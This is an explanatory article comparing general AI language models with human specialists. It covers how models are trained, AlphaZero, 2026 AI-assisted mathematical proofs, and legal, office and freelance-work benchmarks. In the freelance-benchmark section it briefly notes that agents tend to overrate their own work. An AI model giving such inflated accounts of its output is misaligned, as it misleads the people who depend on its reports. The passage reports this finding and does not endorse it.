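# General AI Language Models and Superhuman Performance in Specific Fields: How Large the Gaps Are and Why Closing Them Takes Work Field by Field

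## What are a general language model and superhuman performance?

A general language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. People use these models in many fields, to answer questions, write software, draft contracts or work on mathematics. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A specialised system serves one field; AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins.

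A system is superhuman in a field if it does that field's tasks better than the best human specialists. This requires much less than "artificial superintelligence", which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks. A chess program can be superhuman at chess and useless at everything else. In late 2026, general models outperform the best specialists in parts of mathematics and software, but they often fail to produce work that a law firm's client would accept.

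### How developers build a general model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Formally, it reduces the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens). Knowing what a contract is or how to add fractions improves these predictions, so over trillions of tokens much of that knowledge ends up in the weights without anyone programming it in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised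 chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little reliably except continue text. Given an exam question, it may write another question instead of an answer, because exam papers often list one question after another. Post-training makes the model useful. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, a second model that has learned what people tend to prefer scores the output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an ordinary program, such as a unit test that checks whether code behaves as it should.

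In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a check scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and there are no better attempts to reinforce. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which pretraining on human text usually provides. Verma advises fine-tuning on examples first, and giving partial credit if the scores still stay at zero.

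Most leading developers keep their training methods private, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published its own in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion weights. It was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by "mid-training" on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of agents at work. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy in each of five domains: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. Each copy practised in a simulated setting, for instance with a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. Merging the five copies into one model took a few minutes and kept most of what each had gained. The leading companies may well work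 differently, but part of this general model's skill came from separate work on each domain.

### From model to agent

A model on its own takes in text or images and outputs more text or images. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, carries out the actions it specifies and keeps the process going. The model and its scaffold together make an agent.

For example, Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for legal work in May 2026. Each task consists of an instruction, a file of client documents and a requirement to produce finished work that a lawyer could review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). The scaffold sends the instruction to the model, which replies with a request, such as to open a lease. The scaffold opens the lease, adds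 its text to the model's context and prompts the model for the next step. Through further requests, the model can search, run code, draft, check and edit in any order. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra found that agents that revised a draft after checking it had a pass rate 1.5 percentage points higher on average. This is only a correlation, but the difference is sizeable given that the best model passed just 7.1% of tasks.

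An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside run of Harvey's benchmark, added a reminder for models that stop working without declaring the task finished. Previously, stopping this way ended the attempt. Agents also use a lot of inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 6.9 million tokens, 29 minutes and $10.55 per task.

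### Four levels of performance

Claims that AI "can do" a profession tend to slide between four levels.

| Level | What the system has to do | A lawyer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | Pass the field's own examinations | Pass a licensing exam |
| Set task | Match a competent professional on one specified piece of work | Write a memo from a file that someone else has assembled |
| Whole job | Decide what needs doing, do it and answer for it | Run a client's matter from first meeting to filing |
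| Superhuman | Do the field's tasks better than every human specialist | Produce better work than the best lawyers in the field |

General models have reached the exam level in law. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine. They also do well on short set tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) traces the best score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems, from roughly 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026.

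Harvey's tasks are longer, and the scores depend heavily on what one counts. On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's ranking. It satisfied 96.3% of the individual criteria but passed 27.1% of tasks, because a task passes only if the work meets every one of its criteria. Having many criteria per task could produce this gap. If a typical task had 35 criteria, each with an independent 96.3% chance of being met, about 27% of tasks would pass. Real errors cluster, though, so a model can satisfy fewer criteria than another and still pass more tasks. Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, satisfied 95.6% of criteria and passed 25.0% of tasks, while Wonder Full satisfied 96.1% and passed 23.3%.

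The strict rule makes sense for legal work, where one missed clause can spoil an otherwise good memo. But it also makes every model fail a task if even one criterion is impossible to satisfy, and Harvey removed 17 such criteria from the set of 120 tasks. Two language models grade the work, and the ranking includes no human lawyers, so it is hard to know how many competent associates would pass.

Even a perfect score would not mean that a model had done the whole job, because someone would already have written the instruction and collected the documents. Zhang and colleagues report that by October 2026 no model had fully completed a single matter on LegalReasonBench, which tests longer legal reasoning. (They work for micro1, which makes the benchmark, but they reach the same conclusion from independent benchmarks.) Lawyers are also responsible for what they file. Under the New York court rules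 described in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), anyone who files an AI-assisted document must independently ensure that it contains no invented cases. The filer's signature certifies this review, and a court may sanction a filer who skips it.

Google DeepMind has a scale that ranks AI systems against skilled adults. As summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a system is "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. Placing a legal model on this scale would require scores from many lawyers on the same tasks. The scale also doesn't specify how large a task the percentile refers to. A system could outperform everyone at drafting a clause but be unable to manage a whole legal matter. This is hardly a problem in chess, where playing the game is nearly the whole job.

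### Two routes to superhuman performance

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman chess without learning from any human games. Its neural network takes a board position and returns two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the final result, v. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, guided by p and v, and arrives at an improved set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces the quantity

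l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found, and the third keeps the weights θ from growing too large. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better targets to learn from.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Its opponent was always as weak as it was, so every decisive game gave it a winning side to learn from, and it avoided the problem of scoring zero on every attempt. It played 44 million training games in nine hours. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program already far above human level. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

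The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. AlphaZero was general only in a limited sense, because Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but trained a separate copy for each. A general language model, by contrast, uses one set of weights for law, chemistry and poetry.

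The method depended on what the paper calls "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The rules let the program compute the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The search could not look ahead without computing positions, and there would be no z to learn from without an exact score. Most professions lack both abilities. No rule computes how a judge will respond to a motion or a patient to a drug, and the outcome may take years to arrive and depend partly on luck. Practice is also expensive. At $10.55 an attempt, 44 million runs through Harvey's tasks would cost about $460 million before grading.

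General models work without a simulator by starting from human text, which records what specialists did in situations that no program can replay. DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, similarly started from databases of human games. Text covers a wide range of subjects, but imitation alone offers no obvious way to surpass the best of the people who wrote it. To do that, a model needs practice with a score. It can get this in mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and unit tests provide feedback roughly as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. This probably helps explain why general models first overtook the best specialists in parts of these two fields.

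A model can improve even when the score it is trained on is rough. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with "semi-verifiable" rewards, where another language model grades the answers. Models trained with graders that cut the estimated cost of grading by about 99% scored, on average, only 1 to 3 points below the best result. But the models being trained were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and had plenty of room to improve towards the standard of stronger ones. Taking a model beyond the best doctors is harder, because the grader would have to recognise work better than any it had learned from.

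### Three gaps between models and specialists

People often speak of "the gap" between AI and human experts. There are at least three, and they can move independently.

The ability gap is the difference between how well a model and the best humans perform the same task. It can close or reverse. In chess, it closed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, counts that match among the milestones that did not signal the arrival of general AI.

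The job gap is the difference between doing set tasks and doing a whole job. Burnham illustrates it with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office work in which the model receives the documents a task needs and must produce a document in return. He thinks a top score would show that people can hand over self-contained tasks of this kind, much as programmers now hand over bug fixes. Programmers' working day has changed, but the profession remains. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is more wary of such tests. He said that if he had known in 2020 that AI would answer hard graduate-level science questions, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than followed.

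That disappointment could have a second source, a use gap between what models can do and what organisations use them for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) cites the group's own polling, which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Some of the restraint is deliberate. Corporate clients restrict their law firms' use of AI, for example. Zhang and colleagues assume, without testing it directly, that a client allows AI on a matter if the expected benefit b is at least ρv, where v is the value at stake and ρ is the perceived risk per dollar. Under this rule, clients allow AI on the largest matters last, and a better model doesn't change their decisions until they believe it is better.

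People can also start using AI for a task before it does the task well. In US federal civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, the share with a party who had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Zhang and colleagues think cheap AI drafting plausibly contributed to the rise, though they leave the exact cause open. They also point to evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

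## Where does AI already outperform the best human specialists?

The clearest cases are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the part of computing that proves theorems about algorithms. In 2026 general models went further than specialists in both fields by solving problems that the specialists had worked on for decades. The models also did some work that people already knew how to do, but in a fraction of the usual time. In those cases they may only be faster than the specialists.

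### Problems that specialists had failed to solve

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a row gives n − 1 pairs. Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

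The construction can be described with a set of points and a set of arrows of length 1, with every arrow drawn from every point. If the arrows mostly lead to other points in the set, the number of pairs one unit apart is about half the number of points times the number of arrows. Refuting Erdős's conjecture requires the number of arrows to grow as a fixed power of the number of points, and in his grid it grows more slowly. The model replaced the grid with points from more complicated number systems, which have a "degree" f that can be as large as one likes. In these systems the number of points and the number of arrows both grow exponentially with f, so the number of arrows grows as a fixed power of the number of points. Some arrows lead outside the set, but too few to cancel the gain.

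OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. The company ran it on a collection of Erdős problems, and it solved this one. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, report that the model generated the proof in one shot and that people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians in all, read the argument, found it valid and published a simpler version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later formalised the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, while taking two older published results as given. It also compares this with a separate formalisation of about 33,000 lines.

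This comparison with specialists is unusually fair because so many of them had tried to solve the problem. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

Two months later, on July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions that take in several complex numbers and return the same number of outputs, each a polynomial in the inputs. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space near a point. If it is a constant other than zero, the function can be reversed near any point. The conjecture was that the function could then be reversed everywhere, again with polynomials.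 According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the function. Ramos and colleagues verified the function in Isabelle, another proof checker, and other people posted checks in Lean the same day.

Alpöge was also behind the year's most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, after developing it with an internal version of Claude over about six weeks. The human contribution was larger than in the unit distance case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved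 Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he doesn't yet understand every part of the argument.

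He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. In Lean, an author spells out every definition and step so that a small program, the kernel, can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The kernel can't check whether the stated theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis or whether the assumptions are acceptable, so people had to check both. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof a day after the release. Their members had run several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a wrong argument. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors,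 according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, a 99.6% reduction according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026).

Three days after Alpöge's release, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. "Linear time" means that the number of steps is at most proportional to the number of possible links, m. Since 2000, the best algorithm that used no random choices had needed about m × α steps, where α grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network that could exist. The gap hardly mattered to engineers, but theorists had wanted to close it for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November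 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three as writing that the main ideas came entirely from an AI, GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal human intervention, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

Other theorists now divide the work in a similar way. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is about routing a network's traffic along a tree without overloading any link. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the initial algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is. The human authors then found a simpler decomposition, replaced a subroutine and wrote the paper. For *A Better Lower Bound for Sublinear Metric Steiner Tree* (2026), the authors built their own scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. This system found a new minimum for the number of distances an algorithm must look up in a related network problem. The authors verified the argument independently before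 rewriting it.

### Work that people could already do

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a proof written for specialists leaves out many steps that a computer-checked version must include. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the computer-checked proof in 11 days under one researcher.

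Software has a similar case. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is almost 49,000 lines of the original per day, far more than any engineer could read carefully, let alone rewrite. Because the new program should behave like the old one, tests can compare the two on thousands of inputs, although passing them is weaker evidence than a Lean proof, which covers every case.

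In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a well-defined answer. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. A world expert would typically need up to a day for each. The model is therefore cheaper and faster than experts, though experts can also solve these problems. It may also be more accurate, since several of its correct answers were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

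### Why an answer can be easy to check and hard to find

The Jacobian counterexample shows the difference well. It consists of three polynomials in x, y and z. To check it, one takes the nine derivatives (each polynomial with respect to each variable) and multiplies out their determinant. Everything containing x, y or z cancels, leaving a constant. Then one needs two different inputs with the same output. No function can then recover the input from the output, so the conjecture is false. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, on the mathematics blog Quantum Calculus, includes a short program that verifies the example.

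Finding the polynomials is much harder than checking them. The first begins with (1 + xy)³z, which contains a term of degree seven. A polynomial in three variables has 120 possible coefficients up to that degree, so three polynomials have 360. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ candidates. A computer that had tested a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁰. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. Claude must have had some way of narrowing the search.

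The Riemann proof shows the same imbalance between finding and checking on a larger scale. It took about six weeks to find. Two independent checkers then accepted it in roughly 3 and 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Quick checks have limits, however. Computer scientists have known since 1992 how to verify in linear time that a given tree is a minimum spanning tree, according to lecture notes from the University of Illinois. Such a check would catch any wrong tree the new algorithm produced, but it couldn't establish that the algorithm is right and fast on every possible network. That requires a proof, and Khanna, Putterman and Song had to verify theirs.

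### What the successes have in common

All these tasks had a precise goal and an exact standard for whether the model had reached it. The work was entirely in text or code, so no one had to wait for an experiment, a customer or a court. Failed attempts did little harm, so the model could try again.

These conditions reinforce each other. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. A program that can check each attempt quickly and exactly can then pick out a correct answer. Without a check, the user has 300 answers, of which about three are right, and can't tell which. A fast, exact check therefore makes a model that is usually wrong very useful, and it can also provide a score to train on.

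Lean is used this way in several of the year's results. OpenAI announced in September that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had written its results fully in Lean, and that a rival team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had also used it.

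The unit distance proof fits the explanation less well. It was an ordinary written argument, and specialists in the relevant mathematics, whose time is expensive and scarce, checked it. The same is true of the algorithms that theorists verified by reading. The standard in these cases was exact, since a proof is either valid or it isn't, but applying it took expert labour. The model also seems not to have needed many attempts at the unit distance problem, if it really produced the proof in one shot.

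The physics calculations fit this explanation even less well, because no proof checker exists for them. Chandra and colleagues could mark the answers because they had solutions to compare them with, though some of those solutions were wrong. A physicist doing a new calculation has no solution to compare with. The model still got 49 answers right, which suggests that an easy check at the time of use is helpful but not essential. A model may learn careful reasoning from problems that have such checks and apply it to problems that don't, though how far this carries over varies by field.

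Being able to check answers is also not enough by itself. *AI #189* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, allotting an average of three hours of computing per problem. Because mathematical claims are so precise, answers to the other 410 could presumably be checked about as well, but the release did not include solutions to them. Anthropic had itself asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's success with it, and that attempt failed, although it produced a different new result.

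Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, gives a plausible explanation of why AI succeeded on the unit distance problem. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that most people believed, see more exotic number systems as worth exploring, and know enough about a distant branch of number theory to complete the argument. Few people would do or know all of this. A model has been trained on texts from both fields, and it can spend a week on an idea that will probably fail without the career risk a mathematician would face.

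Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Each extra bit doubles the search. For the unit distance problem, the hint "look for a counterexample" was surprising, but it is only one bit. Gowers guessed that the whole list of hints for that problem was fairly short, and that models might for now have an advantage mainly on problems of this type. He also bet that progress would continue.

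The Riemann hypothesis needed a proof, not a counterexample, which counts against the idea that models succeed only by trying unlikely constructions until one works. But Alpöge chose the approach and found the substitute for Stepanov's technique. In Gowers's terms these are hints, perhaps substantial ones, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found them without him. The Riemann proof therefore shows how far a model and a very good mathematician can get together, and the unit distance result is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

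### How far the comparison with specialists goes

Comparing models with mathematicians on lists of open problems favors the models. A problem stays on such a list only until someone solves it, so the human score is always zero, and a model that solves 18% of the list looks far superior. A fair comparison of general mathematical ability would require giving both the same new questions, including some that weren't chosen for being famous or clearly stated.

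Mathematicians also do more than answer questions. In all the cases above, people decided which problems were worth attempting and then had to make sense of the answers. Bloom wrote that human researchers had significantly improved the unit distance proof, even though the original was completely valid. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain the form of the counterexample, but they could account only for which terms appear in the polynomials, not for their coefficients. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, told reporters that he was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it slightly unsatisfying, and noted that no human yet fully understands it (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

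Some of this work may be temporary, since Claude shortened the Riemann proof by a factor of more than 200 within a week, and models may become good at explanation too. Other parts of the job have little to do with finding proofs. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Clément Canonne (2026) asks his fellow theorists to work out what society pays them for. His candidates include creating knowledge for its own sake, spreading it, training students and solving problems that matter to industry. Breaking a record on a famous problem contributes directly to only some of these.

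The same caution applies to software. Sumner's port began with a complete working program, which already answered almost every question about what the new one should do. Engineers who build something new have to find out what users want, choose among designs that no test can rank, and deal with the consequences for years. Porting half a million lines in 11 days is superhuman, but it doesn't show how well Claude would do that other work.

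A model that is good at hard problems isn't necessarily useful for ordinary ones. In *AI #197* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning tree algorithm, seemed to Mowshowitz more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his own work.

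## How often does AI work meet professional standards?

Experts prefer an AI's version to a professional's more often than not on some kinds of paid work, but on others a client would reject almost everything an agent produces. The professional standard is lower than superhuman performance, since the work only has to be good enough that a paying client or employer would accept it from a competent professional. Several groups have measured how often AI meets this standard by giving agents tasks that professionals either did for money or wrote to resemble their jobs.

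### Office documents

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wide range of office work. It includes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, about five occupations that consist mainly of computer work and have the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client, using the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

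To score a model, experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which comes from a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so the researchers graded only a subset of 220 tasks. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which experts rank the model's work at least as high as the professional's. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best rate, 47.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Epoch AI's review of three such tests, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

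GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%, for a win-or-tie rate of 74%. If two equally good professionals also tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%, so the model was well ahead of the professionals it competed with. The win-or-tie rate doesn't measure how many of the model's documents a client would have accepted, because a client might have accepted both versions of a document or neither. The judgments are also noisy. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

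Some early failures were basic. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues added a prompt telling GPT-5, which usually hadn't looked at its pages, to turn them into images and inspect them. This eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

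Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs a cheaper version of GDPval in which a language model compares the work of two other models. This version ranks models but can't show how they compare with people, because it includes no human work. Mowshowitz points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Opus 5.5 still ranked above the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on this version in November 2026.

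Scores are lower on *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each. For each task, an AI agent works in one of 33 simulated workplaces full of files, many of them irrelevant. In one task it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, but the folders also contain another client's documents and privacy laws from outside the EU. A language model checks the answer against a list of facts. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 30% of tasks on its first attempt. Mercor's reviewers used language models to make the tasks harder, so the score may understate how well a model would do on ordinary work in these professions.

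### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a real client would accept the work. The researchers bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly through Upwork. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the input files and the freelancer's work. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

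Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that requires dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also needed projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. As a result, the index leans towards animation, graphic design, architecture, audio and 3D models, with less of the writing and research that dominate GDPval.

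The evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. They count a project as automated only if the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers first tried checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, according to the index's official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. But almost every project fails, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would agree on close cases, which matter more as models improve.

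The best scores have risen quickly:

| Published | System | Share of projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
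| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the model it released on November 9. Some press reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%.

A score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. With this many projects, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be luck. Other differences in the table could be luck, such as Opus 5.5's lead of about one project over GPT-6 Astra.

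The jump is striking partly because Fable 5.2 improved so little on some other tests. Mowshowitz calls the gain on the Remote Labor Index "large and important", but reports that Fable 5.2 scored just 7.2% on Harvey's legal benchmark, up from 6.4% for Opus 5.5. One plausible reason for the difference is that Fable 5.2 is much better at visual work. It scored 75% without tools on BenchCAD 2.1, a test of computer-aided design, while the best earlier Claude model scored 49%. Design skill would help with many freelance projects but not with a legal contract.

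### A ring that a client would reject

In one brief, a client wants a new version of their engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a narrow oval with pointed ends) replacing the emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with trimmed corners) at its centre. The agent gets a reference photo and a table of specifications, and has to deliver an updated 3D model of the ring and photorealistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

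The project requires changing the stone's shape and fitting the prongs, the small metal claws that grip the stone, to the new outline. The images should also show the same ring as the model, because a jeweller would work from the model.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July update to the index, shows the results from three AI models next to the freelancer's. Fable 5's ring is much better than those of earlier models and looks fine at first glance, but the Center describes the simple rounded shape of its prongs as low-effort and considers the design unprofessional. The Center believes no client would accept the ring, or either of the other two Fable 5 projects on display, as finished work.

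Early agents often failed in cruder ways. Scale Labs sorted their failed projects by type of fault, and some projects had several. Poor quality affected 45.6% of them, with some resembling a child's work. Another 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too soon, and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. In 14.8%, the parts didn't match, as when a house changed shape from one view to the next. The ring suggests that by July the best model was failing for reasons that a professional might discuss with a junior colleague.

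### Better tools and bigger budgets

In the first round, agents had one hour per project, a $30 budget and little relevant software installed. The researchers later extended the time limit and added software, so the rise in scores isn't entirely due to better models. Even with these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 3.75% of projects.

By July 2026 the conditions were far more generous. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and with a powerful graphics chip if the project required one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center also added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and the Center found this step especially useful, but it didn't measure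 how much of the improvement came from the critic.

In the July results, Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, although both worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same kind of critic. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but the Center raised it because Fable 5 costs more per token and would otherwise have run out of money on too many projects. Most of the difference between the two therefore probably comes from the model.

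Even at $150 per project, an agent isn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on all 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000 for 38 acceptable results, or about $950 each, compared with the freelancers' average charge of $633. The actual cost was lower because the Center chose budgets that most runs wouldn't exhaust, but a customer would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable results among the 240.

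### An automated judge that was too generous

To make this search much cheaper, the Center built an automated judge. This agent opens the freelancer's files and the AI's files in the appropriate applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about 3% of the projects from four earlier systems, as the human evaluators had.

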